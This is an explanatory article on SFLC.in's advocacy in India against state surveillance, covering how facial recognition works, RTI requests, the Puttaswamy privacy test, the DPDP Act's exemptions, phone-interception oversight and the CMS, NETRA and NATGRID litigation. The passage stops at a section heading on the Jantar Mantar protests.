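# SFLC.in's advocacy on facial recognition and state surveillance in India

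## SFLC.in and the right to privacy in India

SFLC.in (Software Freedom Law Center, India) is a donor-supported legal organisation in New Delhi that works on privacy, free speech and free software. For more than a decade it has contested surveillance by Indian governments, including the interception of calls and internet traffic, police searches of face databases, and face checks at airports and in welfare schemes. India has no statute specific to facial recognition, so SFLC.in's arguments rest mostly on the constitutional right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2017, and on a data protection law whose main duties do not take effect until May 2027.

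### The organisation and its tools

When the Software Freedom Law Center (2010), a New York legal practice for free-software developers, announced its Indian branch, SFLC.in, in August 2010, it planned for the branch to work on licences, software patents and open standards rather than privacy. Mishi Choudhary, a lawyer from New Delhi, founded the branch as an independent society under Indian law. Its first funding came from the American centre's donors and a grant from the Open Society Institute, part of George Soros's philanthropy. Choudhary led the organisation until 2017 and then resigned, according to SFLC.in's *Know Our Team*; unpaid volunteers fill its governing body and advisory board.

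Funding has become difficult for SFLC.in. An Indian organisation needs registration or prior permission under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010, before it can take donations from abroad. SFLC.in's *Transparency* page describes several years of applications for registration that the government has neither approved nor refused, though it did grant some of the prior permissions. SFLC.in now relies heavily on domestic donations. It has given up its office and full-time staff, and depends on volunteers and pro bono lawyers. An organisation in that position can still send an information request or join a petition, but would find it harder to test a police camera system in the field.

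SFLC.in advocates in four ways. It files RTI requests, which ask public bodies for information under the Right to Information Act, 2005. It writes reports, including a two-part study of facial recognition in public services. It sends letters and submissions to government and issues public statements. After reports that police were scanning faces at protests in Delhi in July 2026, SFLC.in called on the Government of India to halt such systems. It also litigates, usually with others. In 2020 it joined the Centre for Public Interest Litigation in a Delhi High Court case against three central government surveillance projects. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), which has also campaigned against police facial recognition, is a separate organisation with its own requests, reports and lawsuits.

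### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that turns a face image into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. The software first finds the face in a camera image or uploaded photograph and adjusts it to a standard size and position. A neural network then converts the face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The network is trained so that photographs of the same person produce much more similar lists than photographs of different people.

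The software compares two templates by calculating a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows in space. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. Any score above a threshold the operator chose in advance counts as a match. Raising the threshold causes more true matches to be missed, especially when the light is poor or the photograph is old, while lowering it causes more strangers to be wrongly matched, so no setting removes both errors.

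How much the errors matter depends on how the software is used. Verification compares one face with one claimed identity, as at an airport gate. Identification compares one face with many stored faces to find out who the person is, as in a police search. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, an impostor at the gate has one chance in 100,000 of passing as somebody else. Police who use the same software to search for one photograph among a million stored faces should expect ten false matches. The chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent if the comparisons are independent. Live cameras that check 20,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 5,000 people make 100 million comparisons, which would produce about a thousand false alarms.

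Police can raise the threshold for large searches, or treat the results as leads for an officer to check. Whether they do depends on what they buy and what rules they set. SFLC.in's *Analysis of the Facial Recognition Technology-enabled Surveillance Landscape in India* criticises tender documents for giving arbitrary accuracy rates and making no allowance for false positives or false negatives. It also found that the agencies using these systems had no common definition of a "criminal". Some meant people with previous offences, while others included people awaiting trial or merely accused. The definition determines whose faces are in the database, and therefore who can be returned as a false match.

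Inaccuracy is only part of the privacy problem with facial recognition, and a perfectly accurate system would make the rest worse. A traveller at a gate knows about the check and has claimed an identity for the system to verify, whereas someone walking past a street camera has made no such claim and may never learn of the search. To find one wanted man in a crowd, the software has to make a template of every face, and anyone whose photograph is already in the database loses their anonymity in public. At a protest, this produces a list of who attended. Verification is also risky, because an operator who keeps the templates from the gate can use them to identify people later.

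### How an RTI request proceeds

Before anyone can argue about such a system in court, someone has to establish that it exists and what rules govern it. The RTI Act gives citizens the right to request this information, so groups usually file in an individual's name. The applicant writes to the relevant body's public information officer, pays a small fee (ten rupees for central bodies) and need not give a reason. The officer has 30 days to answer, or 48 hours where a person's life or liberty is at stake, and failure to answer in time counts as refusal.

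An applicant whose request is refused has 30 days to appeal to a more senior officer in the same body. That officer must decide within 30 days, or within 45 if they give written reasons. The applicant then has 90 days to file a second appeal with the Central Information Commission or its state counterpart, where the officer who refused the request must justify the refusal. After that, the remaining route is a writ petition in a high court. If a system changes every year, the police may have already replaced the equipment in question by the time a request has gone through all these stages and been answered.

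Public authorities usually refuse requests for information about surveillance under a few provisions of the Right to Information Act. Section 8(1)(a) covers information whose disclosure would harm the sovereignty, integrity or security of India, among other state interests. Section 8(1)(h) covers information that would impede an investigation or prosecution. Section 24 exempts listed intelligence and security organisations, such as the Intelligence Bureau, from the Act, except for information about allegations of corruption or human rights violations. An applicant can challenge the section 8 exemptions under section 8(2), which permits disclosure where the public interest outweighs the harm.

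SFLC.in (2014) reported in March that the government's electronics and IT department had given it a list of the websites blocked in 2013 but withheld the blocking orders. In May, it reported that the government had refused to reveal its procedure for intercepting phone calls. The second refusal is more telling, because disclosing the procedure would not identify any suspect.

### The 2017 Puttaswamy judgment

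The constitutional argument comes from *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. Puttaswamy, a retired high court judge, challenged Aadhaar in the Supreme Court in 2012. Aadhaar is the national scheme that links an identity number to a resident's fingerprints, irises and photograph. The government argued that the Constitution does not protect a right to privacy, citing a 1954 judgment by eight judges and a 1962 judgment by six. The court convened a bench of nine judges to decide that question alone.

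On 24 August 2017 all nine judges held that privacy is a fundamental right. Their joint order places it within the right to life and personal liberty in Article 21 and among the other freedoms in the Constitution's chapter on fundamental rights, and it overrules the two older judgments so far as they held otherwise. The test for when the state may intrude on privacy comes from the judges' separate opinions, not the order. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for four judges, required a law, a legitimate state aim and proportionate means. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added procedural guarantees against abuse. Lawyers call these four requirements the Puttaswamy test.

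Consider how the test would apply to a police force that scans crowds for wanted people.

- **Legality.** The force must point to a law that authorises the intrusion. A tender or an internal circular is a poor candidate. The state's likely reply is that its general powers to prevent and investigate crime are enough, and much of the dispute over FRT in India is about whether such general words can carry so specific a power.
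- **Legitimate aim.** The state passes easily here. Chandrachud's opinion gives national security and the prevention and investigation of crime as examples.
- **Proportionality.** The means must have a rational connection with the aim and must not exceed the need. A search for one murder suspect in footage from one street is easier to defend than a permanent scan of everybody at a protest site. Error rates matter here too, since a system that mostly flags the wrong people does little for its aim.
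- **Safeguards.** A court would ask who approves a search, who checks it afterwards, when the police delete the images and what a person can do about a mistake.

Chandrachud also wrote that people do not surrender their privacy merely by being in a public place, which rules out the simplest defence of street cameras, that they film only public places. But the nine judges did not examine any surveillance system, and their judgment alone does not make FRT unlawful. A court still has to apply the test to a particular deployment and the evidence about it.

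On 26 September 2018, five judges decided the Aadhaar challenge itself in a second judgment in the same litigation, with the same name. By four to one, they upheld most of the scheme, including its use for welfare. The majority used a more detailed version of proportionality, under which a court asks whether a less restrictive measure would have worked equally well.

SFLC.in's writing sometimes conflates the 2017 and 2018 judgments. Its July 2026 statement attributes a test of "necessity, proportionality and least restrictive use" to the 2017 judgment, and its earlier analysis of FRT uses almost the same words. Necessity and proportionality appear in the 2017 opinions, but the least-restrictive inquiry, as a distinct step, comes from the 2018 judgment. The formula also omits legality, which is probably SFLC.in's best point, since it complains that no dedicated law governs these systems. Elsewhere,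 the July statement lists the requirements as legality, necessity and proportionality, which is closer to the 2017 text.

### The DPDP Act and its exemptions for the state

In August 2023, Parliament passed a general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act). It imposes duties on the "data fiduciary", who decides why and how personal data is processed, and gives rights to the "data principal", the person the data is about. Section 17 makes exceptions to many of these duties and rights, and two of its provisions matter most for surveillance.

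The exemption in section 17(1)(c) of India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) covers data processing in the interest of preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting an offence "or contravention of any law". It applies without a government notification. It also doesn't require the processing to be necessary, although the neighbouring exemptions for legal claims and courts do. *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026) contrasts this with Europe, where a separate directive on police data processing limits the purposes of processing and how long data is kept, and provides for an independent supervisor.

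In its analysis of FRT, SFLC.in wrote that this exemption makes the fiduciary's obligations and the individual's rights inactive. This is nearly right, but two duties still apply. The fiduciary remains responsible for compliance, including for work a contractor does on its behalf (section 8(1)), and must take reasonable security safeguards against a data breach (section 8(5)). A police force that let its face database leak could in principle face a penalty of up to 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion). The Act would not require it to tell the people in the database, because the exemption removes the duty to report breaches (section 8(6)).

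The July 2026 statement describes section 17(1) more loosely, as exempting "the State and any of its instrumentalities", but the subsection lists purposes and situations, and clause (c) names no type of body. A private company that processes facial data to detect offences may well be exempt under clause (c), but a state department that processes data for an unrelated purpose is not.

Section 17(2)(a) is the broader exemption. It covers only such state bodies "as the Central Government may notify", so the government must first name a body in an official notification. None of the Act's duties, including data security, then apply when that body processes data in the interests of sovereignty, security, public order or the like. The central government's own processing of data the body passes to it is also exempt. SFLC.in's analysis overstates the exemption by applying it to any state body that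 processes data for these purposes.

Striking down section 17(1)(c) would give a person scanned in the street only limited protection. The rights in sections 11 and 12 to see one's data and to have them corrected or erased belong to people who previously consented to the processing, and people scanned in a crowd are not asked for consent. Section 7 separately lets the state process data without consent to perform a function under any law, and section 17(4) exempts state bodies from the duty to erase data that have served their purpose. The main duties the police would regain are to keep data accurate when using them for decisions about people, to report breaches and to provide a complaints procedure. If the government designated them as significant fiduciaries, they would also have to carry out audits and impact assessments. These duties are worth having, particularly the duty of accuracy,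 but they would not amount to a law on police surveillance.

As of early December 2026 most of this lies in the future. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, the amendment to the RTI Act |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people give and withdraw consent |
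| 13 May 2027 | The duties, the rights and the section 17 exemptions |

IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that the second stage had begun. Until the third stage begins, the duties do not apply to the police, so they do not need the exemptions. SFLC.in pointed out that the older data security rules of 2011 bind only companies. The Puttaswamy test is therefore the main legal limit on police FRT.

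The amendment to the RTI Act, by contrast, already applies. Section 8(1)(j) used to protect personal information only with qualifications, including a test of larger public interest. It now exempts any information "which relates to personal information". This makes it easier for officials to withhold, for example, the names of the officers who approved a purchase. Anandan concludes that the amendment has closed the citizen's route to learning what the state holds, but that goes too far because the general public-interest override in section 8(2) remains.

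These provisions are before the Supreme Court. The transparency activist Venkatesh Nayak filed a challenge in February 2026, arguing that sections 17(1)(c) and 17(2) provide the basis for a surveillance regime without safeguards. The court issued notice on 16 February but refused to suspend the Act, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026). SFLC.in has its own petition with the journalist Geeta Seshu, a member of its advisory board. SFLC.in's *Geeta Seshu & Anr v. Union of India & Ors* page lists objections to the state's broad powers over personal data, the loss of compensation for data breaches, the lack of an exemption for journalism and the Board's dependence on the government. The judges joined the petition to the other challenges, according to The Tribune's *SC asks Centre to respond to petition*. On 27 October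 2026 the court issued notice on a new request for a stay and set the next hearing for 17 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026).

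## Telephone and internet interception

India has no statute on facial recognition, but it has long had one on intercepting messages. Section 5(2) of the Indian Telegraph Act, 1885 allowed central and state governments to intercept messages, and later phone calls, only in a public emergency or to protect public safety. The interception also had to be necessary or expedient for one of five purposes: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, or preventing incitement to an offence. The Telecommunications Act, 2023 has replaced the 1885 Act but keeps both conditions.

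Section 69 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) gives a similar power over data on computers and networks, but does not require an emergency or threat to public safety. It also adds the defence of India and the investigation of any offence to the permitted purposes. An agency investigating an ordinary fraud could therefore obtain an order for the suspect's emails, but should not get one for phone calls. Internet providers that refuse to help with an interception face fines and up to seven years' imprisonment, according to The Hindu's *India violating privacy of Internet users* (2014).

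### Who signs and who reviews

The procedure for phone taps comes from a case that the People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), a human rights group, brought in the Supreme Court after reports that politicians' phones had been tapped. The court decided *PUCL v. Union of India* in December 1996, though lawyers usually date it to 1997, when it appeared in the law reports. The judges did not strike down section 5(2), but held that tapping without a fair procedure violates privacy and free speech. PUCL wanted a judge to approve each tap in advance. The court said only a statute could require this and, referring to British practice, had senior officials check one another instead. PRS Legislative Research's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception* points out that Britain now requires a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

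The government turned the court's scheme into Rule 419A of the Telegraph Rules. Under this rule, the Union or a state home secretary signs an interception order after considering whether other reasonable means would work. Lok Sabha's *Interception of Telephone* (2015), a minister's written answer in the lower house of Parliament, sets out the exceptions. In "unavoidable circumstances", which the rule does not define, an authorised joint secretary may sign. In remote areas, or for operational reasons, the head or second most senior officer of the agency may approve a tap. That officer must tell the home secretary within three working days, and the tap must stop if the home secretary has not confirmed it within seven.

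A Review Committee then checks the orders. At the centre, its members are the Cabinet Secretary, the Legal Affairs Secretary and the Telecom Secretary. It meets every two months and can set an order aside. It also reviews orders under section 69. No judge is involved at any stage, all three reviewers work for the government whose orders they review, and nobody ever tells the person whose phone was tapped.

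The 2023 Act was an opportunity to change this. The telecom department published draft interception rules in August 2024, and PRS Legislative Research found no change in who issues orders, who reviews them or how long officials keep the material. According to Digital Watch's *The Indian Department of Telecom proposes new interception rules*, the draft dropped the penalties for telecom companies that break the interception rules. PRS Legislative Research also objected that the draft kept the requirement to destroy records of the orders after six months unless officials still need them. The PUCL judgment had only required the destruction of copies of the intercepted material, and without the orders a court or Parliament has little to examine later.

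The Internet Governance Project's *Privacy in Peril* (2024) calls the new framework a significant expansion of state power, which seems too strong a description of the changes to interception itself. The more important expansion may be in separate draft rules on telecom cyber security, which allowed the government to demand "traffic data" from companies. PRS Legislative Research warned that the definition of this data was loose enough to cover the content of calls and messages, and that the safeguards for interception orders would not apply.

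SFLC.in's *Comments on the draft Telecommunications Rules, 2024* asked for judicial or other independent review, a clear definition of emergencies, independent audits of data retention and graded penalties for companies. The comments contradict themselves by calling the draft a verbatim copy of Rule 419A and also saying it lacks key safeguards in that rule. SFLC.in also asks the government to limit interception to public emergencies and public safety, which the Act already does. Its best proposal is that the government regularly publish the number of interception orders, for instance every quarter, which would cost little and would not identify suspects.

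The government notified the final rules in December 2024. The Hindu (2025) reported that the telecom department had ignored the demands for independent oversight but had accepted a request for secure communications between telecom companies and the government.

### What SFLC.in's requests revealed

In the absence of official statistics, most public discussion of the scale of phone tapping in India relies on one answer that SFLC.in received in 2014. It was the last of five replies that SFLC.in's *Information received under RTI for surveillance* describes:

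| Request | Sent to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Prime Minister's Office, which forwarded it to NATGRID | A cabinet committee had approved NATGRID, which used 13 crore rupees (130 million) in 2010–11 |
| January 2012 | Controller of Certifying Authorities | 73 requests for user data to internet companies in 2011 |
| May 2013 | Department of Telecommunications | A refusal on security grounds, then, on appeal, copies of answers ministers had given in Parliament about the CMS |
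| December 2013 | Delhi Police | 26 companies had expressed interest in supplying internet monitoring equipment |
| March 2014 | Ministry of Home Affairs | 7,500 to 9,000 central telephone interception orders a month, without the number each authority issued |

The successful appeal over the CMS yielded only documents that were already public. The reply about user data was more surprising, because the Controller's main job is to license the companies that issue digital signatures. The list of 26 companies shows that the Delhi Police wanted monitoring equipment in 2011 and that there was a market for it, but it records only expressions of interest and does not show what the police bought.

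SFLC.in published these findings in *India's Surveillance State*, a 68-page report released at the Internet Governance Forum in Istanbul in September 2014. A grant of US$3,000 helped pay for the legal research, according to Web We Want's *India Surveillance State*. The report's main claim was that the central government issues more than 100,000 telephone interception orders a year, as Firstpost's *Big Brother's listening* (2014) reported. This rounds up a little, since 7,500 to 9,000 orders a month is 90,000 to 108,000 a year. SFLC.in also called the scale of surveillance "truly staggering" once state orders were added, although it had no total for the states.

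Social media users saw the number as an accusation against Narendra Modi's government, which had been in office for only a few months. SFLC.in (2014) issued a correction the day after the press coverage began. The latest reply was dated 12 May 2014, so the figures were from the previous government's term.

The Leap Blog's *India's communication surveillance* (2018) repeated the number and criticised the lack of systematic reporting against which to check it. The number also appeared in the July 2018 report of the Srikrishna committee, an expert group, led by a retired Supreme Court judge, that the government had asked to propose a data protection law. The committee attributed the figure to a "recent" RTI application, doubled it to cover the two months between meetings, and concluded that the Review Committee had an "unrealistic task". PRS Legislative Research was still using the 2014 figure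 a decade after the ministry supplied it.

In August 2021, the lawyer for SFLC.in and its co-petitioner read the Srikrishna passage to the Delhi High Court, according to SFLC.in. The committee's endorsement strengthens the argument about oversight but does not corroborate the number, which almost certainly came from SFLC.in's own request.

### Reviewing 15,000 orders in one meeting

At 7,500 to 9,000 orders a month, the Review Committee has 15,000 to 18,000 to review each time it meets. Reading each for one minute would take 250 to 300 hours, or 31 to 38 eight-hour days. If the three secretaries met for one full working day, they would have less than two seconds per order. They are among the most senior civil servants in the country and also review orders to block websites.

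The orders average 340 to 410 a day over 22 working days. One official who worked on nothing else for eight hours a day would have only 70 to 85 seconds to read each request, weigh the alternatives, record reasons and sign the order.

SFLC.in and its co-petitioner infer from these numbers that officials issue and review orders mechanically. The numbers support the narrower conclusion that the three secretaries cannot personally examine each order. They may have staff who sort the orders, or may read a sample.

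The figure is more than twelve years old and covers only telephone orders by the central government, so it leaves out orders by the states and orders for internet data. It also counts orders rather than people. Officials can renew an order, and a suspect with two phones may need two orders, so the number of people could be well below the number of orders. But an order can also cover a "class of messages", which could raise the number of people affected.

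In March 2015 the member of Parliament Asaduddin Owaisi asked whether the authorities were tapping more than 9,000 phones a month, and the communications minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, gave a lower figure. He replied that the Union Home Secretary issued about 5,000 orders a month on average. The number may have fallen after the change of government, or the two answers may have counted different things, since the earlier figure was for the whole central government and could include orders signed by joint secretaries. The breakdown by authority that the ministry withheld from SFLC.in would probably have shown which explanation was right. Even at the lower figure, each review meeting would have to cover 10,000 orders, which would take 167 hours to read at a minute each.

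More recent totals have been harder to get. In December 2018 Apar Gupta of IFF asked the home ministry how many orders it had issued under section 69. The ministry refused on security grounds, and later said it no longer had the records, which is possible because orders are routinely destroyed. The security argument is hard to reconcile with the ministry's decision to give SFLC.in a similar monthly average in 2014.

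### The case against CMS, NETRA and NATGRID

Rule 419A is designed for cases where an official chooses a target and signs an order, which somebody then carries out. In 2020 the Centre for Public Interest Litigation (2020) and SFLC.in petitioned the Delhi High Court against three projects that they said went beyond this model.

The Central Monitoring System (CMS) lets agencies tap phones without involving the phone company's staff. Previously an agency took its order to the company, where a designated employee arranged the interception. With the CMS, the agency enters the target's number itself. The system can also analyse call records, which show whom a person called, when and from where. In 2013 the telecom department amended operators' licences to require operators to connect to the CMS at their own expense. By July 2019 a centre in Delhi and 21 regional centres covered the whole country,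 and in January 2020 the department confirmed that the system was running under the safeguards of Rule 419A.

A company employee is a weak check on the state, but he was the only person outside government who saw the order. The government can reply that a tap is less likely to leak if fewer people know of it. In 2010, for example, the press obtained tapped conversations between the corporate lobbyist Niira Radia and politicians, businessmen and journalists.

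Network Traffic Analysis (NETRA), a system developed by a defence research laboratory, scans internet traffic for words such as "bomb" and "kill". The petitioners' account of its design relies on press reports, which describe 300-gigabyte storage nodes at more than 1,000 locations on internet providers' networks. If the reports are right, NETRA cannot be keeping everything it scans, because a busy 10-gigabit link would fill a node in four minutes. Encryption also hides the text of many messages from a keyword search. Even with these limits, NETRA remains open to the objection that it scans everyone's traffic to find a few suspects, without an official first deciding whom to target.

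The National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID) is meant to give security agencies access to 21 existing government databases containing tax, bank account, card payment, immigration and travel records. It does not intercept messages. SFLC.in learned from an RTI reply dated 9 June 2011 that data from airlines and telecom companies would go into NATGRID. The government exempted the grid from the RTI Act the same day.

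The legal case against each of the three projects is different, although the petitioners present them as one system of "360 degree" surveillance. The CMS relies on an interception statute, so the dispute over it is mainly about safeguards. NATGRID is more vulnerable under the first part of the Puttaswamy test, which requires a basis in law, because a power to intercept messages does not obviously authorise pooling bank and travel records. The petitioners say no law governs this profiling. They also argue that people will speak less freely if they know the state can assemble such a profile.

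They asked the court for a permanent halt to the projects and for a permanent independent body, judicial or parliamentary, to issue and review interception orders. The case for such a body is strong, because people cannot challenge a tap they never learn of, and some challenges succeed. In October 2019, for example, the Bombay High Court ordered the destruction of recordings that the Central Bureau of Investigation had obtained through unlawful taps. The Srikrishna committee had also found that review by officials alone falls short of practice in Germany, Britain and South Africa, and called the gap "potentially unconstitutional".

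It is unclear whether a High Court can supply the remedy. The petitioners quote a line from the 2017 privacy judgment that leaves the balance between individual and state interests to "the judicial mind". They read it as support for judicial approval of interceptions, but it more naturally describes a court's role when somebody challenges a state action. In PUCL, which binds the High Court, the Supreme Court said that prior judicial scrutiny needs a statute. The petitioners would more easily obtain a decision that the existing safeguards are inadequate than an order creating a new institution.

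The High Court issued notice on 2 December 2020, which required the government to respond but did not halt the projects. SFLC.in welcomed the notice as a major boost. The government filed an affidavit, withdrew it and filed another, which the petitioners' lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, said was much the same. According to The Statesman, the government said that the systems give agencies no blanket permission, that a competent authority must approve each interception, and that NATGRID will provide selected information about selected entities rather than profile people in real time.

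The petitioners accept that agencies need a lawful order to retrieve what the systems collect, so the disagreement is about what happens before retrieval. The government says privacy is safe as long as somebody authorises each use. The petitioners say that continuous collection already intrudes on everyone, and that it makes the requirement to try other means first pointless, because the intercepted data are always the easiest option.

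The court never held a full hearing on these positions. In August 2021 it ordered three ministries to file detailed replies, repeated the order in September, and in January 2022 gave them a "last opportunity". The court adjourned the case or did not take it up on eight of the 15 dates that SFLC.in lists between November 2020 and April 2023.

SFLC.in brought a separate petition to the Supreme Court over Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that takes over a phone, making network interception unnecessary. *Degree Chouhan vs. Union of India*, the Pegasus petition on SFLC.in's website, draws on foreign law reform reports to argue for judicial oversight and for telling people about unlawful surveillance. In October 2021, the Court appointed a technical committee, which found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined but could not establish that the malware was Pegasus.

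In January 2023, the petitioners in the Delhi case filed an affidavit with new evidence from an article by the journalist Aroon Deep in the news outlet Entrackr. The article used an RTI response to report that internet providers already gave the government full access to web traffic. Bhushan made a larger claim in court, that all internet traffic goes through the CMS. A provider can enable an agency to tap any connection without sending it a copy of everything. The article's claim still matters because it came from the industry that operates the networks. The judges gave the government six weeks to reply.

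In April 2023 the government produced two petitions already pending in the Supreme Court, one by PUCL and one by the politician Mahua Moitra, and said they raised similar issues. The High Court remarked that SFLC.in's case should join them. SFLC.in and the Centre for Public Interest Litigation then asked the Supreme Court to transfer the case, which made sense for them because that court can reconsider its own PUCL judgment. The Supreme Court issued notice on 10 October 2023 and listed the request for 10 November, according to Outlook India's *SC Seeks Centre's Stand On Plea For Transfer Of PIL*. SFLC.in's record of the High Court hearings ends in April 2023, and SFLC.in's *SC seeks Centre’s stand on plea for transfer of PIL* does not report the outcome, so it is unclear whether the transfer went through or which court now has the case.

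## Police facial recognition

No Indian statute requires the police to obtain an order before running a facial recognition search, though they need one signed by an official to tap a phone. Outsiders have had to work out from tenders and news reports which forces run such searches. SFLC.in tried to do this in a two-part study written around the time Parliament passed the DPDP Act in 2023.

### SFLC.in's map of deployments

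The first part of SFLC.in's *Deployment of Facial Recognition Technology for State Surveillance and Monitoring* covers uses ranging from policing to office attendance and pensions. In most of the police examples, a camera or an officer supplies an image of a face, and software searches police records for a match. SFLC.in wrote that these systems connect to the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), the national database that links about 15,000 police stations. A match in one state can therefore bring up a record made in another.

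| Place | What SFLC.in described |
|---|---|
| Delhi | Police screened everyone entering a rally by the Prime Minister in December 2019 and sent the images live to a control room |
| Uttar Pradesh | The Trinetra app lets 1,470 police stations search 511,000 criminal profiles, even from a sketch |
| Maharashtra | Police combine face images with fingerprints, palm prints and iris scans in one searchable system |
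| Andhra Pradesh | Officers' smart glasses recognise 15 faces at a time and can work offline with up to a million stored faces |
| Railways | A 250-crore-rupee (2.5 billion) camera programme covers 983 stations; Bengaluru's main station has 157 cameras for 250,000 people a day |

SFLC.in calls facial recognition "extremely valuable" to law enforcement and credits it with speeding up some detective work, identifying unclaimed bodies and helping to trace missing children. The evidence for these benefits is thin. For example, SFLC.in reports that railway police rescued 603 boys and 368 girls from stations in 2021, but does not say how many of them were found through a face match.

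SFLC.in counted 126 systems nationally as of June 2023, costing 1,499.41 crore rupees (about 15 billion), but its footnote appears to lead to an *Analytics India Magazine* article from March 2023. The figures probably come from IFF's Panoptic tracker, which records both the number of systems and their cost. By June 2024 the tracker listed 170 systems costing 15.13 billion rupees, according to Biometric Update's *India has 170 facial recognition systems, but only a handful are operational*. The 44 extra systems added less than 1 per cent to the total cost, which suggests that the tracker had no price for many of them.

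Only 20 of the 170 systems were operational, and most of the others were still being tendered, bought or installed. SFLC.in was therefore almost certainly wrong to describe all 126 as "deployed". The news reports it cites for the Andhra Pradesh glasses and for a similar system in Srinagar have headlines about plans to acquire the technology, yet SFLC.in wrote that the Srinagar system had helped to prevent terrorism.

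In the second part, SFLC.in argued for regulation when companies develop the systems, when the state deploys them, and in legislation. At the development stage, it wanted privacy protections designed into the software and clear limits on how long anyone can keep the images. It feared that vendors could retain or retrieve them, and asked whether the foreign supplier of the Bengaluru station's equipment, which came from Belgium, would have access. SFLC.in had no evidence that it did, and selling a camera does not by itself give the seller access to the pictures. But a remote maintenance contract might, so the tender should specify whether the supplier gets access.

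SFLC.in objected that the police are not required to test a facial recognition system, train its operators or study its effect on minorities before using it. The police could do all of this without a new law. SFLC.in bases its case for legislation on the DPDP Act's exemptions for policing, which leave the constitutional right to privacy as the main limit on police use of the technology.

### False matches in a crowd

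SFLC.in complained that tenders do not account for false matches. These can outnumber correct matches even when the software wrongly flags only a small share of people. Suppose that cameras scan 10,000 people and the police are looking for 10 of them. If the software detects 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,990, it produces 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones.

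So slightly more than half of the alerts point to the wrong person, although the supplier could truthfully advertise that its software clears 99.9 per cent of the people the police are not looking for. If the police want only one person in the crowd, about 11 in every 12 alerts are false. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the second crowd has fewer wanted people to find and about as many strangers to mistake for them.

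The police can reply that an officer needs only a few minutes to compare 19 alerts with the stored photographs. That check would remove many mistakes, but others would be hard to spot because the strangers the software flags tend to look like the wanted person. SFLC.in's complaint holds up because a buyer cannot judge a system by a single "accuracy" figure. The buyer needs to know how often the system misses wanted people and how often it flags others, at the size of database the police will use. South Western Railway announced that trials at the Bengaluru station in 2019 had achieved "100% matching with accuracy", but without the number of strangers in the trial, that result doesn't show how the cameras will perform on 250,000 people a day.

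### The national face-search system

The central government planned to let police across the country search a single collection of photographs. In mid-2019 the National Crime Records Bureau, which also runs CCTNS, invited bids for an Automated Facial Recognition System, later called the National Automated Facial Recognition System (NAFRS). Internet Freedom Foundation's *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System* puts the estimated budget at 308 crore rupees (3.08 billion). The software would gather photographs from existing databases and search them for a suspect's face. The bureau extended the deadline for bids several times, then cancelled the tender on 22 June 2020 and issued a revised one.

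The most important change was dropping the original tender's requirement to integrate with CCTV. Under the revised tender, the project would neither install cameras nor connect to existing ones. IFF thought this contradicted other parts of the tender, which added crime-scene images and videos as a source and required links with the police's "existing crime analytics solutions", a term the bureau did not define. An officer can upload a clip of a robbery without connecting the system to a live camera, so the contradiction is weaker than IFF suggests. But the clip may show dozens of bystanders, whose faces could be searched along with the robber's.

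Other revisions made the project harder to assess. The bureau replaced its list of source databases with the phrase "dynamic police databases" and dropped the international technical standards that bidders had to meet. It also added a requirement for "N:N" searches, which compare many faces with many others. These searches could be used to remove duplicate records or to check everyone in a video against the whole database. IFF pointed out that the term has several definitions and that the tender gave no purpose for the searches.

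The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), not SFLC.in, sent the legal notices against the project. *IFF's Legal Notice to the NCRB on the Revised RFP* records one notice dated 18 July 2019 and another sent after the bureau revised the tender. Both asked the bureau to withdraw the tender because no law authorised the system. The bureau argues that NAFRS only automates the comparison of photographs that police officers already make by hand. This is a fair answer for a single photograph of a robbery suspect, but a weaker one for searches of many faces at once, which no officer with an album could do. Searching by hand also takes enough time that police will do it mainly in serious cases, whereas software makes it easy to look for anyone.

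It is unclear whether SFLC.in has filed anything of its own about NAFRS, or whether the system was running by late 2026. A Supreme Court petition filed in July 2026 over police surveillance in Delhi seeks to have protesters' data deleted from CCTNS and the national fingerprint database, but does not mention NAFRS.

### Delhi's cameras and databases

Delhi Police has its own camera network and did not wait for a national system. The network has about 25,000 cameras, including those of the metro and the railways, according to IFF figures in The News Minute's *Explained*. When Home Minister Amit Shah opened the latest phase in February 2026, 2,100 of the cameras had AI software, and the police planned to add 10,000 cameras in the first phase. The software can detect faces, read number plates, recognise hand gestures and estimate crowd density.

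It is unclear whose faces the police are searching for. In 2025 a senior officer said the database held just over 20,000 known criminals. Press reports that year put it at around 300,000 records, and a later report at about 350,000. The sources may have been counting different things. In 2019 *The Indian Express* had found three datasets: more than 150,000 "history-sheeters", people on whom the police keep a file; 2,000 terror suspects; and "rabble-rousers and miscreants" compiled from footage of protests. Someone who had only attended a protest could have been included in the third dataset.

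The home ministry told Parliament in 2025 that the system operates under a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022, which allows its use to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". The police described a narrower practice a month and a half after the order, in an RTI reply that Rahim (2026) cites in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*. They said they generally used the software for missing persons, heinous crimes and unidentified bodies.

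The police also said in the reply that they treat a similarity score of 80 per cent as a match. Each company's software calculates its scores differently, so 80 per cent could be strict in one product and lax in another, and it is not the probability that a match is right. Rahim calls the threshold arbitrary and scientifically unvalidated. The police could answer him by publishing how often their software is wrong at that score. According to RTI replies that IFF obtained, the police did not carry out a privacy assessment before introducing facial recognition.

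### The Jantar Mantar protests

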